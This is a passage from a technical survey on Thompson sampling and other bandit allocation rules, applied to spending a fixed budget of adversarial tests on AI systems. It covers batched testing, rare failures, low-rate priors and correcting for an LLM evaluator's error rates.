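up to logarithmic factors, where Δ_min is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. They also proved that no rule can do much better. To match the logarithmic regret of the sequential case, again up to logarithmic factors, a tester needs at least on the order of ln T / ln ln T batches. To match the gap-free regret of order √(KT), the tester needs on the order of ln ln T. Choosing the size of each batch in light of earlier results doesn't change these requirements.

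The proof of the lower bound treats the tester's allocation as a guess about which arm is better. No results arrive during a batch, so the tester's split between two arms depends only on earlier tests. If those tests don't show which arm is better, the worse arm has a substantial chance of getting at least as many tests as the better one. The larger the batch, the more regret this mistake adds. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) uses the same argument to prove a lower bound on the regret from a large third batch.

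For T = 10,000, ln T / ln ln T is about 4, ignoring the constant, so fifty batches look like plenty. The factor T^(1/B) supports this, since it is 100 with two batches, 2.5 with ten and 1.2 with fifty.

Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, give a version of the rule that shows where the factor comes from. Let q = T^(1/B). In batch i, each remaining arm gets about qⁱ tests, so each batch has about q times as many tests per arm as the one before. Suppose a weak arm needs c tests before the results can rule it out. If it has had slightly fewer than c when a batch ends, it stays in for the next batch, and by the end of that it may have had about q × c. Adding up this excess over all the weaker arms gives a regret of at most

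9 T^(1/B) ln(2KTB) × Σ 1/Δᵢ.

In the running example, this guarantee allows nearly two million missed failures, when there are only 100 to find. The rule itself is also little help here, because it drops an arm only if the leader's observed failure rate is higher by a set margin. After 82 tests per arm, that margin is still 0.67, while the true failure rates differ by at most 0.01. The rule would divide 8,200 tests equally among the arms, in 15 batches, without dropping any. It would then put the last 1,800 on the arm with the highest observed failure rate, which may not be the best one.

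### Thompson sampling with growing batches

In 2021 three groups analysed batched Thompson sampling. Karbasi, Mirrokni and Shadravan (2021), in *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling*, start from flat Beta priors and fill each batch with independent draws. The batch ends as soon as the total number of tests for any arm reaches a power of two. No arm's number of tests can therefore more than double within a batch, so the counts the tester draws from are never badly out of date. The regret has the same order as the Lai–Robbins limit, and the gap-free bound of order √(KT ln T) also carries over from the sequential case. The number of batches is at most of order K ln T, and in simulations it grew in proportion to the number of arms.

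This dependence on K rules the method out for the running example, which has only 50 rounds. One is a power of two, so the first test of any arm ends a batch, and the tester would need 100 batches just to try every arm once. Giving every arm 100 tests would take 700 batches.

*Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) reduces the number of batches by counting cycles instead of tests. A cycle ends when the tester picks a second arm. If the tester picks arms 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, the first cycle covers the first three tests and the second covers the next two. At the start of each batch, the rule gives every arm a limit of α times the number of cycles it has appeared in so far (rounded up, and at least one). The batch ends with the first cycle in which some arm reaches its limit. A long run on one favoured arm is a single cycle, so batches become very long once the tester is nearly sure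 which arm is best.

Their theorem bounds regret by a constant times ασ² Σ ln T / Δᵢ, and also by a constant times σ√(αKT ln T). Here σ² sets the width of the posteriors, which are Gaussian instead of Beta, and α can be at most 5σ²/4. The number of batches is never more than

1 + K + K log_α(T/K).

The average number of batches is of order K ln ln T when the failure rates are fixed. For the running example with α = 2, the upper limit is 765 batches. The bound on the average doesn't help much, because it also grows as the gaps between failure rates shrink.

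Gaussian posteriors are also a poor fit for rare failures. With α = 2, σ² must be at least 1.6, so after 100 tests an arm's draws still have a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best arm's advantage of 0.01 is so small compared with that noise that the tester would choose almost at random. A Beta posterior narrows much faster when an arm keeps passing its tests, reaching a standard deviation of about 0.01 after 100 tests without a failure.

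Karpov and Zhang use their exact shares with batches that grow by a factor of T^(1/B), and drop any arm whose chance of being best is below a hundredth of the leader's. For two arms, they prove a regret of order T^(1/B) ln T / Δ with B batches. They haven't proved this for more arms, but in their experiments with more arms, the rule needed far fewer batches than Karbasi and colleagues' doubling rule. On many datasets, it also had lower regret than sequential Thompson sampling.

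*Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), a second paper by the Stanford pair Kalkanlı and Özgür, proposes a simpler way to set the batch size. The next batch has 1/p tests, rounded down, where p is the second-highest probability of being best among the arms. With 100 equally promising arms, this gives a batch of 100. If the leader has a 60% chance of being best and the runner-up 20%, it gives a batch of five, because the tester still has something to learn from each result. The batches grow as the runner-up's probability falls. A pipeline that always runs 200 tests at once can't follow this schedule.

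### Batches of a fixed size

Most of these methods need to choose their own batch sizes, starting small and ending very large. Even when the sizes are fixed in advance, they usually grow. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026), which studies arms that share information through a measure of similarity, gives batch i a size of T^(1−aⁱ), with a between 0 and 1. With a = ½ and 10,000 tests, the first four batches contain 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,624 tests, and the last contains the remaining 113. In a test pipeline, the batch size usually depends on how many runs the hardware or budget can support at once, and it stays the same throughout.

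Karbasi and colleagues compared their doubling rule with Thompson sampling in equal batches, using ten arms with yes-or-no results. With the same number of batches, equal sizes gave higher regret than the doubling rule, and for the first few hundred tests they also did worse than a sequential UCB rule. Over 1,000 tests, equal sizes still gave much higher regret even with four times as many batches. When the budget is short, equal batches make the tester choose too many of the tests with too little information.

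Over a long enough budget the difference disappears. In their asymptotic paper, Kalkanlı and Özgür prove that Thompson sampling with Gaussian posteriors keeps its sequential regret in the limit, with

regret / ln T → Σ 2/Δᵢ

as T goes to infinity. The condition is that each new batch contains fewer tests than some fixed power, below 1, of the number of tests so far. Batches of 200 satisfy this eventually, as does any other constant size, and the tester doesn't have to choose the sizes. But at T = 10,000 the formula gives about 184,000 missed failures for the running example, so the limit is a very long way off.

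Provodin and colleagues bound the regret for equal batches at any budget. With b tests per batch, regret over n tests is higher than in the sequential case, but at most b times the sequential regret over n/b tests. A tester who repeated every choice b times and learned only from the first result would make b copies of the mistakes in a sequential run of n/b tests. A real batch tester uses all the results, so should do at least as well. The paper proves the bound only for two arms, and assumes that the sequential rule's average regret per test keeps falling and that more information about the best arm always improves the rule's choices.

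If the bound also held for 100 arms, it would be about 98 failures for the running example, roughly the regret of equal shares. Almost every one of the first 50 sequential tests would go to a weaker arm, losing about 0.49 failures in total, and the bound multiplies that loss by the batch size of 200. Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Batch Learning in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, find the same multiplication by batch size when an arm's score depends linearly on its known features.

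*Thompson Sampling with Unrestricted Delays* (2022) proves a regret bound in which late results add a term instead of multiplying the whole bound. In its simulations, ordinary Thompson sampling matched or beat algorithms designed for delayed results. The proof assumes that each delay is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Delays in a batch of 200 tests don't fit this assumption because they depend on a test's position. The tester makes 199 more choices before seeing the first test's result and none before seeing the last test's result.

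Kandasamy and colleagues cover a fixed number M of parallel tests with Gaussian noise. Up to constants, they bound the expected difference between the best possible score and the best one found in n tests by

√(ξ_M × ln(n) × Ψ_n / n).

Ψ_n is the most information that n tests can give about all the scores, and ξ_M measures how much the tester could still learn from the pending tests. The sequential bound omits ξ_M but is otherwise the same. If the arms are independent, ξ_M can grow exponentially with the number of pending tests, because each may be the first test of a new arm. An opening phase of somewhat more than M tests reduces ξ_M to a constant. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) also analyses fixed-size batches, for a related sampling rule with Gaussian priors and noise.

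Esfandiari and colleagues drop the assumption that failure rates stay fixed, which might suit a tester whose system changes between rounds. If the tester fixes the batch sizes in advance, the best achievable regret, compared with always testing the best single arm, is of order √(T(K + T/B)), up to logarithmic factors. This is about 1,700 in the running example, which is 1.7 times the sequential figure and again far more than the number of failures available.

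None of these theorems gives a useful figure for how many fewer failures the tester finds by using batches of 200 in the running example. As a rough estimate, if batching only put the tester one batch behind, then after 10,000 tests it would have found about as many failures as a sequential tester finds in 9,800. The difference is at most two failures on average, because 200 tests of even the best arm produce only two. The actual loss could be larger, because a batch can also give too many tests to an arm like C.

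The size of the first batch can matter much more. With a flat prior, the tester spreads this batch over all the arms, no matter how large the batch is.

| Tests in the first batch | Average tests per arm | True failures missed in this batch | Chance that it contains a true failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 2.0 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.8 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 49 | 61% |

Most of the loss in the top row would occur even without batching, because a sequential tester would probably see no failure in the first 200 tests either, and would have no better idea of where to look. With 5,000 tests in the first batch, a true failure probably occurs during the batch, but the tester can't follow it up until half the budget is used.

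When run times vary, the tester may not need batches. Kandasamy and colleagues also analyse an asynchronous version, which starts a new test whenever one finishes, using the results available by then. With M tests running in parallel, each new choice can be missing the results of up to M − 1 earlier tests, so the batch version does slightly better for a given number of tests. But a batch has to wait for its slowest test, and they prove that for a given amount of time, the asynchronous version has lower regret in the long run than either batches or sequential testing. They assume that run times don't depend on the scores. If an agent takes longer on the runs where it fails, the first results to come back will make an arm look safer than it is.

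## What rare failures do to exploration and regret

Even if the tester saw every result before choosing the next test and the evaluator never made a mistake, Thompson sampling would do little better than equal shares in the running example. This is partly because 10,000 tests are few when the best of 100 arms fails once in 100 runs. The rest is due to the flat prior, which a tester can change.

### Why a flat prior spreads the budget evenly

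Under a flat prior, an arm that has passed n tests without a failure has the posterior Beta(1, n + 1), with mean 1/(n + 2). The mean reaches 1% after 98 clean tests. Running that many tests on all 100 arms takes 9,800 tests, nearly the whole budget, and a harmless arm's estimated failure rate would then still equal the best arm's true rate.

Thompson sampling tests the arm with the highest draw, and the highest of many draws is well above the mean. With 100 clean tests on every arm, the highest draw averages about 5%, although no arm in the example fails anywhere near that often. Each of the 99 harmless arms would need about 515 clean tests, or 51,000 in total, before the highest draw among them averaged 1%. Until then, the tester mostly returns to the arms with the fewest tests, because their posteriors are widest, and this keeps the test counts even.

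A true failure changes this only modestly. Suppose each of the 100 arms has had 100 tests and only the best arm has failed, once. The best arm's posterior is then Beta(2, 100), against Beta(1, 101) for the other 99, and it gets about 5.3% of the next choices, roughly five times an equal share. This advantage shrinks with every further clean test. Once the best arm has had about 150 tests with no second failure, the tester chooses it no more often than an arm with 100 clean tests. By a rough calculation, the best arm ends the campaign with around 150 tests instead of 100, and the tester finds two or three true failures on average, compared with 1.9 under equal shares.

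### The cost of ruling out a harmless arm

The Lai–Robbins limit requires about ln T / kl(θᵢ, θ*) tests of each weaker arm. For an arm that never fails, the first term of the KL divergence vanishes, which leaves

kl(0, p) = −ln(1 − p) ≈ p,

where p is the best arm's failure rate. The tester therefore needs about ln T / p tests to rule the arm out. The same number follows from a direct argument. An arm with failure rate p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), and this falls to 1/T when n is ln T / p.

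With p = 0.01 and T = 10,000, that is 916 tests for each arm that never fails, or more than 82,000 for all 90 of them. The nine arms that fail once in 1,000 tests are harder to tell from the best arm and need about 1,370 tests each. The total is around 95,000 tests, nine and a half times the budget.

Each test of a harmless arm costs p in expected failures, so ruling it out costs

p × (ln T / p) = ln T,

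or about 9.2 failures, and p has cancelled out. When failures are ten times rarer, each wasted test costs a tenth as much, but the tester needs ten times as many of them. What does shrink with p is the number of failures available, which is pT. With K arms, the formula allows about K ln T missed failures, so it says something only once pT exceeds K ln T. In the running example it gives 935 missed failures when there are 100 to miss. The two sides meet at about 120,000 tests.

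The formula describes a stage that the campaign never reaches, so it doesn't imply that a good rule would miss 935 failures in 10,000 tests, which would be impossible.

### How long the opening phase lasts

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, divide a bandit problem into three phases. At first the rule tests all arms about equally, and regret grows in proportion to the number of tests. In a transition phase, differences between the arms begin to show. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, when further tests confirm what earlier ones showed. They warn that this phase may be out of reach in applications, especially with many arms.

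They illustrate this with Thompson sampling on six arms with success rates between 0.5% and 5%. Averaged over 500 runs, regret rose almost linearly at first. Even at much larger budgets, it stayed well below the value given by the Lai–Robbins formula, which they say it reaches only when T is extremely large.

One of their theorems covers every rule that gives the best arm at least an equal share of tests on average, whatever the failure rates. For such a rule, the average number of tests on a weaker arm i is at least

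(T/K) × (1 − √(2T × kl(θᵢ, θ*))).

Like the Lai–Robbins proof, this proof compares the original problem with an altered one in which arm i is the best. In the altered problem, the rule must give arm i at least T/K tests on average. When T is small, tests of the arm can't provide enough information to tell the two problems apart.

This guarantee is weak because it ensures at least half an equal share only up to T = 1/(8 kl), which is 12 tests in the running example. A second theorem applies to rules that treat identical best arms alike. Up to T = K/(32 kl), or 311 tests, it guarantees that a weaker arm either gets at least an equal share on average or has, on average, at least half as many tests as the best arm.

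Garivier and colleagues expect the opening phase to last in practice until T is about K/kl, though they prove this only up to constant factors. For the harmless arms in the running example, K/kl is 9,950, so the opening phase would take up almost the whole budget. Splitting the budget equally gives about one unit of information on each harmless arm, but ruling one out takes ln T, or 9.2 units.

### What a well-informed tester could find

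A simpler version of the example helps show how much of this loss is unavoidable. One arm fails 1% of the time, the other 99 never fail, and the tester knows this but doesn't know which arm is the failing one. Until a failure appears, the best plan is to test the arms in rotation, because the arm tested least is always the most likely to be the one that fails. After the first failure, the tester knows which arm it is and gives it the rest of the budget.

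In 37% of campaigns, the first failure doesn't come within 10,000 tests. Averaged over all campaigns, the tester finds about 38 of the 100 failures. No rule can do better on average, because rotation gives the best chance of finding the arm by any given point in the campaign, and nothing is left to learn once it is found. The nine rarely failing arms of the full example would lower the average somewhat, because after a failure from one of them the tester spends a while on the wrong arm.

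Not knowing where to look means missing about 62 failures. Thompson sampling with a flat prior misses about 35 more because one failure in 100 tests doesn't move an arm's posterior far enough ahead of the others.

The same calculation shows that Sellke and Valiant's theorem, which limits Thompson sampling to twice the mistakes of any other rule, is uninformative here. The well-informed tester tests the wrong arm about 62% of the time, and twice that is more than the total number of tests. Knowing that exactly one arm fails violates the theorem's independence condition, but a tester who knows less can't make fewer mistakes when averaged over the failing arm's possible positions. In the simplified example, the limit becomes informative at about 16,000 tests, when the best rule's share of mistakes falls below half.

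### Bounds that take the failure rate into account

The gap-free bound for Thompson sampling, of order √(KT ln T), comes to about 3,000 missed failures in the running example, before any constant factor. Garivier and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee much better, but their worst case uses arms with failure rates of one half and slightly above it, where yes-or-no results are noisiest. By the ln T / kl formula, telling a 50% arm from a 51% arm takes about 46,000 tests, while telling a harmless arm from a 1% arm takes 916. For a given gap between two arms, fewer tests are needed when failures are rare, so a bound that took account of this should be much smaller.

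First-order bounds look like the right tool, because they replace the number of rounds with a quantity that can be much smaller. Bubeck and Sellke (2019), in *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, prove one of order

√(K L* ln T) + K ln T,

where L* is the expected total loss of the best arm. If the best arm loses very little, L* is far below T and the bound is far below the usual one. The proof changes a step that throws away the size of the losses. The standard argument limits each round's regret by how much the result changes the tester's beliefs about which arm is best, on the assumption that a loss could be anything up to 1. The new version weights the change by the loss that the tester expects.

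But this helps little in adversarial testing, where a loss is a test that finds nothing, and even the best arm has a loss in 99% of its tests. L* is therefore 9,900, and the main term falls only from 3,035 to 3,020. An operator looking for the configuration that fails *least* often would get the full benefit, since failures would then be the losses. Bubeck and Sellke also assume that the tester starts with the true prior, so their result wouldn't cover a flat prior in this example even if the losses were small.

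Subtracting gains from 1 turns them into losses without changing regret, but the two can have different regret bounds when outcomes are sparse, meaning that at most s of the d arms have a nonzero outcome in any round. *Gains and Losses are Fundamentally Different in Regret Minimization* (Kwon and Perchet, 2015) explains that the subtraction removes this sparsity. If one arm in 100 has a gain of 1 and the rest have zero, the result is 99 losses of 1. When the tester sees only the chosen arm's result, the paper proves a regret bound of order √(Ts ln(d/s)) over T rounds for sparse losses, but gives only the ordinary √(Td) for sparse gains. These results don't assume fixed failure rates.

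With T = 10,000, d = 100 and s = 1, the upper bounds on regret are about 215 for losses and 1,000 for gains. The paper's lower bound is of order √(Ts), or 100, in both cases, so it leaves open whether some rule could do much better on gains. Its motivating example for sparse losses is a network operator who wants to avoid servers that occasionally fail. A tester wants to find those failures, so they count as gains and the weaker guarantee applies.

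A bound that does shrink with the success rate exists for a different rule. Qin, Jun and Zhang (2023), in *Kullback-Leibler Maillard Sampling for Multi-armed Bandits with Bounded Rewards*, study an alternative to Thompson sampling that gives each arm's chance of selection as an explicit formula. For yes-or-no results, its regret matches the Lai–Robbins limit in the long run. Its gap-free bound is of order

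√(p(1 − p) KT ln K) + K ln T,

where p is again the best arm's rate. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no result, so the first term is small when failures are rare. In the running example it is about 210. The second term is 921, however, and again it doesn't depend on p. The sum is still more than eleven times the number of failures available, before constants.

The table shows roughly how large a budget must be before each guarantee rules anything out. It assumes 100 arms, one that fails at the given rate and 99 that never fail. It ignores unknown constants, which would mostly raise the figures.

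| Best arm's failure rate | At most twice the best rule's mistakes | Long-run regret, K ln T | Variance-based bound | Gap-free bound, √(KT ln T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500 | 9,000 | 19,000 | 120,000 |
| 1% | 16,000 | 120,000 | 220,000 | 17 million |
| 0.1% | 160,000 | 1.4 million | 2.6 million | 2.1 billion |

Apart from the logarithms, the first three budgets grow in proportion to K/p and the last in proportion to K/p². A tester can therefore judge whether a budget is large enough from pT/K, the average number of failures the best arm would produce if every arm received an equal share of the tests. This number is 1 in the running example. The guarantee on mistakes becomes informative at about 1.6, and the Lai–Robbins formula at about 12.

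### The Poisson approximation

It makes sense that p and T appear only as a product. When an arm fails with a small probability p, the number of failures in n tests closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean np. Making failures ten times as rare and the budget ten times as large therefore leaves the problem almost unchanged.

Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events*, use this approximation for a tester who wants to name the best arm with a chosen level of confidence in as few tests as possible. Their motivating case is online advertising, where perhaps one viewer in 1,000 clicks. The KL divergence between two arms with rates p and q becomes

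p ln(p/q) + q − p.

When p = 0, the approximation equals q, which is 0.01 for the harmless arms. The exact value is 0.01005. When an arm with a 0.1% failure rate is compared with one that has a 1% failure rate, the approximation is 0.6% too low.

The approximation simplifies a method called track-and-stop. After each batch, the tester calculates what share of the tests each arm should get to identify the best arm fastest, assuming the observed success rates are exact. The next batch follows those shares, with a minimum number of tests for every arm. The campaign stops when the evidence for the leading arm passes a threshold. Computing the shares exactly is slow, and most batches of rare events add very little information. The approximation reduces the computation to a few one-dimensional searches.

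In four experiments with three or five arms, each run 100 times at 99% confidence, the approximate method needed 1% to 13% more samples. The paper reports that it ran 6 to 12 times faster, but in one experiment the time fell from 97 seconds to 6.6, a speedup of nearly 15 times.

This is usually a bad trade for a tester who pays for every run. With three arms that produce a reward about once in 1,000 samples, the approximate method saved less than ten minutes of computing but used 50,000 more samples (980,000 instead of 930,000). Asgari and colleagues' figures imply an average of 45 cents per software-repair task, and at that price the extra samples would cost about $22,500. The easiest experiment needed 93 times the running example's budget to identify the best of three arms.

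Bhattacharjee and colleagues also assume that rarer rewards are larger, which fits adversarial testing badly. In their model, an arm that gives rewards a tenth as often gives rewards ten times as large, so all the arms have comparable averages. They argue that otherwise one would know in advance which arms have large or small averages. But a tester who counts failures weights them equally, so an arm that fails less often is worse. An arm that never fails has an average of zero, which the model doesn't allow.

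The assumption would make more sense if the tester weighted failures by severity. Suppose one arm causes a minor error once in 100 tests, and another causes an error 100 times as serious once in 10,000. Both arms have the same average severity per test. But the tester would have to know an upper limit on the severity for each arm. The tester could also use an entire budget of 10,000 tests on the second arm and still have a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

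### Starting from a low-rate prior

The flat prior is the easiest part of the problem to fix. A tester who expects failures to be rare can start each arm at Beta(α, β) with a mean near the expected rate. After r failures in n tests, the posterior mean is

(α + r) / (α + β + n).

The prior's two parameters have different effects, and raising β alone isn't enough to concentrate tests on an arm that has failed. Under a Beta(1, 999) prior, which has a plausible mean of 0.1%, if every arm has had 100 tests and only one arm has failed, once, that arm still gets only about 5% of the next choices. Its posterior mean is twice that of an arm with no failures, as it would be under the flat prior. The larger β makes this advantage last longer, until the arm has had about 630 tests instead of 150.

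The first failure multiplies an arm's posterior mean by (1 + α)/α, so the jump is larger when α is smaller. In the running example, the 100 true rates have a mean of 0.019% and a standard deviation of about 0.1%, and the Beta distribution that matches both has α ≈ 0.03 and β ≈ 180. With this prior, an arm with one failure in 100 tests has a posterior mean of 0.37%, about thirty times the 0.012% of an arm with none. The arm then gets more than a third of the next choices. This is much closer to what the well-informed tester does, because under this prior most arms never fail and any failure is highly informative.

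A tester wouldn't know those values in advance but could estimate them from results on an earlier version of the system or from the overall failure count during the campaign. Setting α too low is dangerous because it brings the allocation close to the greedy rule, which gives every later test to the first arm to fail. With α = 0.001, an arm that has failed once in 100 tests gets about 93% of the next choices.

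Even the well-matched prior can send the tester to the wrong arm. If a 0.1% arm happens to fail early, it gets a third of the choices, just as the best arm would. If it then passes every test until it has had 1,200, while the other arms stay at 100 clean tests each, it would still get about 4% of the choices, or four times an equal share. The tester could easily spend a tenth of the budget finding out that this arm isn't worth testing further. A single false flag would have the same effect as a true failure.

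A prior can also reflect which arms look more promising before any tests. Bubeck and Sellke show how much this could help in theory. The standard regret bound for Thompson sampling is √(KTH), where H is the entropy of the prior, which measures the tester's uncertainty about which arm is best. If all 100 arms are equally likely to be best, H is ln 100, or about 4.6, and the bound is about 2,100. Narrowing the candidates to ten equally likely arms halves H but lowers the bound only to about 1,500.

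A sharper bound holds if the tester can rank the arms so that the chance of the i-th arm being best falls off roughly as 1/i². The main term then behaves almost as if there were √K arms, or 10 in this case. That makes it around 300, constants aside, which is still three times the number of failures available. This guarantee is also an average over the prior, so it doesn't cover a tester whose ranking is wrong.

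### Sharing evidence and merging arms

If some arms resemble each other, a failure on one can raise the estimated failure rates of the others. Suppose the 100 arms fall into ten families of ten, and only the ten arms in one family ever fail. Under equal shares, the first true failure comes after about 5,300 tests on average, whether or not the tester shares evidence between arms. There is a 47% chance that it comes from one of the nine weaker arms. If it does, a tester who treats the arms as independent learns nothing about where the best arm is and has to keep searching the other 99. A tester who shares evidence can concentrate on the family and find its best arm in about another 1,000 tests.

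This works only if the families match the way the system actually fails. If the best arm is in a family with nine harmless arms, their clean records lower its estimated failure rate. After 100 tests of each arm, the tester has 900 clean tests suggesting that the whole family is safe, and may stop testing the best arm. When that arm does fail, the harmless arms in its family get some of the extra tests. The bandit rule that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used on airline scenarios benefited from features of the scenarios, but failures were common there, so the tester could soon see whether the features helped.

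Sharing evidence between arms also means losing Sellke and Valiant's guarantee, which holds only for independent arms. Bubeck and Sellke's bounds still apply, since they allow any dependence between arms as long as the prior describes it correctly. But as the figures above show, those bounds are too loose to rule out any amount of regret at this budget.

Merging each family into one broad arm is the extreme form of sharing, and it shortens the search only if failing inputs cluster within families. If the best arm is merged with nine harmless ones, its failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while the number of arms falls from 100 to 10. K/p stays at 10,000, so the search takes as long as before. If all ten failing arms are in one family, that family's failure rate is 0.19% and K/p falls to about 5,300.

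Broad arms also lower the number of failures a tester can expect to find. A tester who put all 10,000 tests on a family with a 0.19% failure rate would find 19 true failures on average, compared with 100 from the best single arm. Regret measured against the best family would be zero, even though the tester would find 81 fewer failures on average. A tester can avoid this by starting with broad families and splitting any family that produces a failure. Splitting is unnecessary if the members of a family are rewordings that all fail at about the same rate.

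Dropping arms at random doesn't help. In the simplified example, a well-informed tester who discards half of the arms at random searches the rest twice as fast, but has a 50% chance of discarding the only arm that fails. The average number of failures found drops from 38 to about 29.

### Graded scores

When failures are rare, most tests return "no failure" and so provide almost no information. A score between 0 and 1 could provide more if near-failures are more common on arms that sometimes fail.

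*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses scores of this kind to test image generators. Its arms are stored examples of earlier attempts. Each starts at Beta(1, 1), and Thompson sampling picks the three with the highest draws to guide the next attempt. If the image's harm score s is below the success threshold, the tester adds s to α and 1 − s to β. A full success adds 1 to α. If the image has drifted too far from the original request, only β increases, by an amount that depends on the drift. All three examples get the same update, so the tester can't tell from the counts which of them affected the result.

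Adding fractions to the counts avoids the noise from the coin flip described earlier, in which the tester converts each score into a random yes or no. But the result is no longer an exact posterior for a sequence of yes-or-no results. With the coin flip, the counts stay whole numbers and the proofs for yes-or-no results still apply.

The possible saving in tests is large. Suppose harmless arms average a score of 0.1 and the best arm averages 0.2. Even if the scores were coin flips with those averages, the ln T / kl formula gives about 250 tests to rule out a harmless arm, instead of 916. K/kl, the rough length of the opening phase, falls from 9,950 tests to about 2,700, which would leave the tester most of the budget to use what it had learned.

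With either method, though, the posterior describes an arm's average score instead of its failure rate. Suppose the best arm scores 1 on the one test in 100 that produces a failure and 0 on the rest, while a harmless arm always scores 0.05 because its outputs mention a sensitive subject. After 100 tests of each, fractional counts give Beta(2, 100) for the best arm and Beta(6, 96) for the harmless one, whose posterior mean is three times as high. More testing won't correct this, because the harmless arm's average score really is higher, so Thompson sampling would settle on an arm that never fails.

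A tester can check for this by counting each arm's true failures separately and comparing the counts with the scores. But equal shares would produce only about two failures in the entire campaign, which leaves almost nothing to compare. So the evidence that near misses predict failures has to come from elsewhere, such as an older or weaker version of the system that fails more often.

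## Evaluators whose error rates are known

In the running example, the evaluator flags 1% of harmless outputs and 90% of true failures. The allocation rules so far do not account for its mistakes. A tester who knows these two error rates can correct for them and calculate how many extra tests the mistakes require.

### From failure rate to flag rate

An arm draws correct flags at the rate sθ and false ones at the rate f(1 − θ), which add up to the flag rate given earlier:

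sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ.

This rises linearly from f for an arm that never fails to s for one that always fails. In the running example, the flag rate is 1% for the harmless arms, 1.089% for the 0.1% arms and 1.89% for the best arm. The best arm fails ten times as often as a 0.1% arm but draws only 1.7 times as many flags.

Precision is the true part of the flag rate divided by the whole:

sθ / (f + (s − f)θ).

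For the best arm this is the 48% given earlier. For a 0.1% arm it is 0.09% out of 1.089%, or only 8%.

Even a much stricter evaluator has this problem if failures are rare enough. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views going to content that breaks its rules. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore tune the labelling prompt to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

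If the tester knows f and s, solving the formula for θ recovers the failure rate:

θ = (flag rate − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates and assumes that s is greater than f. If the two were equal, the evaluator would flag harmless outputs and failures equally often, and its flags would give no information about θ.

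The correction matters most when the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate, f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. With those values, the correction leaves a flag rate of 20% almost unchanged but reduces a flag rate of 5% to about 2%.

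### Correcting the draws

Gajane and colleagues built this relation into a bandit problem motivated by privacy. A website's operators want to learn which items users like, but each user's answer is sometimes flipped at random before the operators receive it, so no single answer reveals an opinion. The operators know the flipping probabilities, so they know how each item's true success rate maps to the observed rate. For random flips, this map is the same straight line as above. The mathematics also applies to an evaluator's mistakes, even though they aren't deliberate.

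Their corrected Thompson sampling works as follows:

1. Keep a Beta posterior for each arm's flag rate, starting from a flat prior and counting flags as if they were failures.
2. Draw one flag rate from each posterior.
3. Convert each draw into a failure rate, using the error rates of the evaluator that checks that arm.
4. Test the arm with the highest converted draw.

Suppose a program that never errs checks arm A, while the running example's evaluator checks arm B. The draws are 1.3% for A and 1.8% for B, so ordinary Thompson sampling would test B. Correcting for evaluator errors leaves A's draw at 1.3% but lowers B's to (0.018 − 0.01)/0.89, or about 0.9%, so the tester chooses A.

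If the same evaluator checks every arm with the same error rates, and s is greater than f, the conversion doesn't change the order of the draws. Ordinary Thompson sampling, with flags entered as failures, then makes the same choices as the corrected version, and the tester doesn't need to know f or s to use it. The running example meets these conditions, so a tester who starts from a flat prior there can simply count flags, and needs to convert the flag rates only when reporting how often the system fails.

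The correction is essential when error rates differ between arms. Suppose the running example's evaluator checks the best arm, which it flags in 1.89% of tests, while an evaluator with a 3% false-positive rate checks a harmless arm. Ordinary Thompson sampling would eventually settle on the harmless arm and miss one failure per 100 tests for the rest of the campaign.

Gajane and colleagues simulated a similar case. The best of ten arms succeeded 90% of the time and the others 80%. The learner received the correct result 60% of the time from the best arm and 90% of the time from the others, so the best arm appeared to succeed 58% of the time and the others 74%. They ran each rule 1,000 times for up to 100,000 rounds. The corrected rules had lower regret than the ordinary ones, and their advantage grew with the number of rounds.

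The same experiment also tested a simpler correction, which converts each result instead of the draw. With the running example's evaluator, a flag would count as 1.11 failures and any other verdict as −0.011. These numbers have the right average, but an ordinary bandit algorithm doesn't account for how much they vary. This method did worse than correcting the draws, even though the map was a straight line.

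A tester who starts from a low-rate prior also needs the correction, even with one evaluator for all the arms. Such a prior describes failure rates, so flags can't go straight into it. Take the Beta(0.03, 180) prior that roughly matched the running example. If the tester enters an arm's first flag as a failure, the arm's mean jumps from 0.017% to 0.57%. By Bayes' rule, however, the probability that the flag marks a true failure is

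sα / (sα + fβ),

which is only 1.5% here. The correct posterior is a mixture that gives a weight of 1.5% to Beta(α + 1, β) and the remaining 98.5% to Beta(α, β + 1). Its mean is 0.025%, about one and a half times the prior mean instead of 34 times.

The mixture gains components with every test, but the tester doesn't have to track them. For r flags in n tests, the tester can multiply the prior at each of many possible failure rates by

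λʳ (1 − λ)ⁿ⁻ʳ,

where λ is the flag rate that goes with that failure rate. This also gives the posterior that Sellke and Valiant's guarantee requires when an evaluator makes mistakes.

### What the correction guarantees

The Lai–Robbins limit has a direct counterpart for flags. Let λᵢ be the flag rate of weaker arm i, and let gᵢ(θ*) be the flag rate that arm i would have if it failed as often as the best arm. Gajane and colleagues prove that, in the long run, any good rule has a regret of at least

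Σ Δᵢ ln T / kl(λᵢ, gᵢ(θ*)).

The proof again alters the problem so that arm i becomes the best. The tester sees this change only as a higher flag rate on arm i, so the KL divergence compares arm i's flag rates in the original and altered problems.

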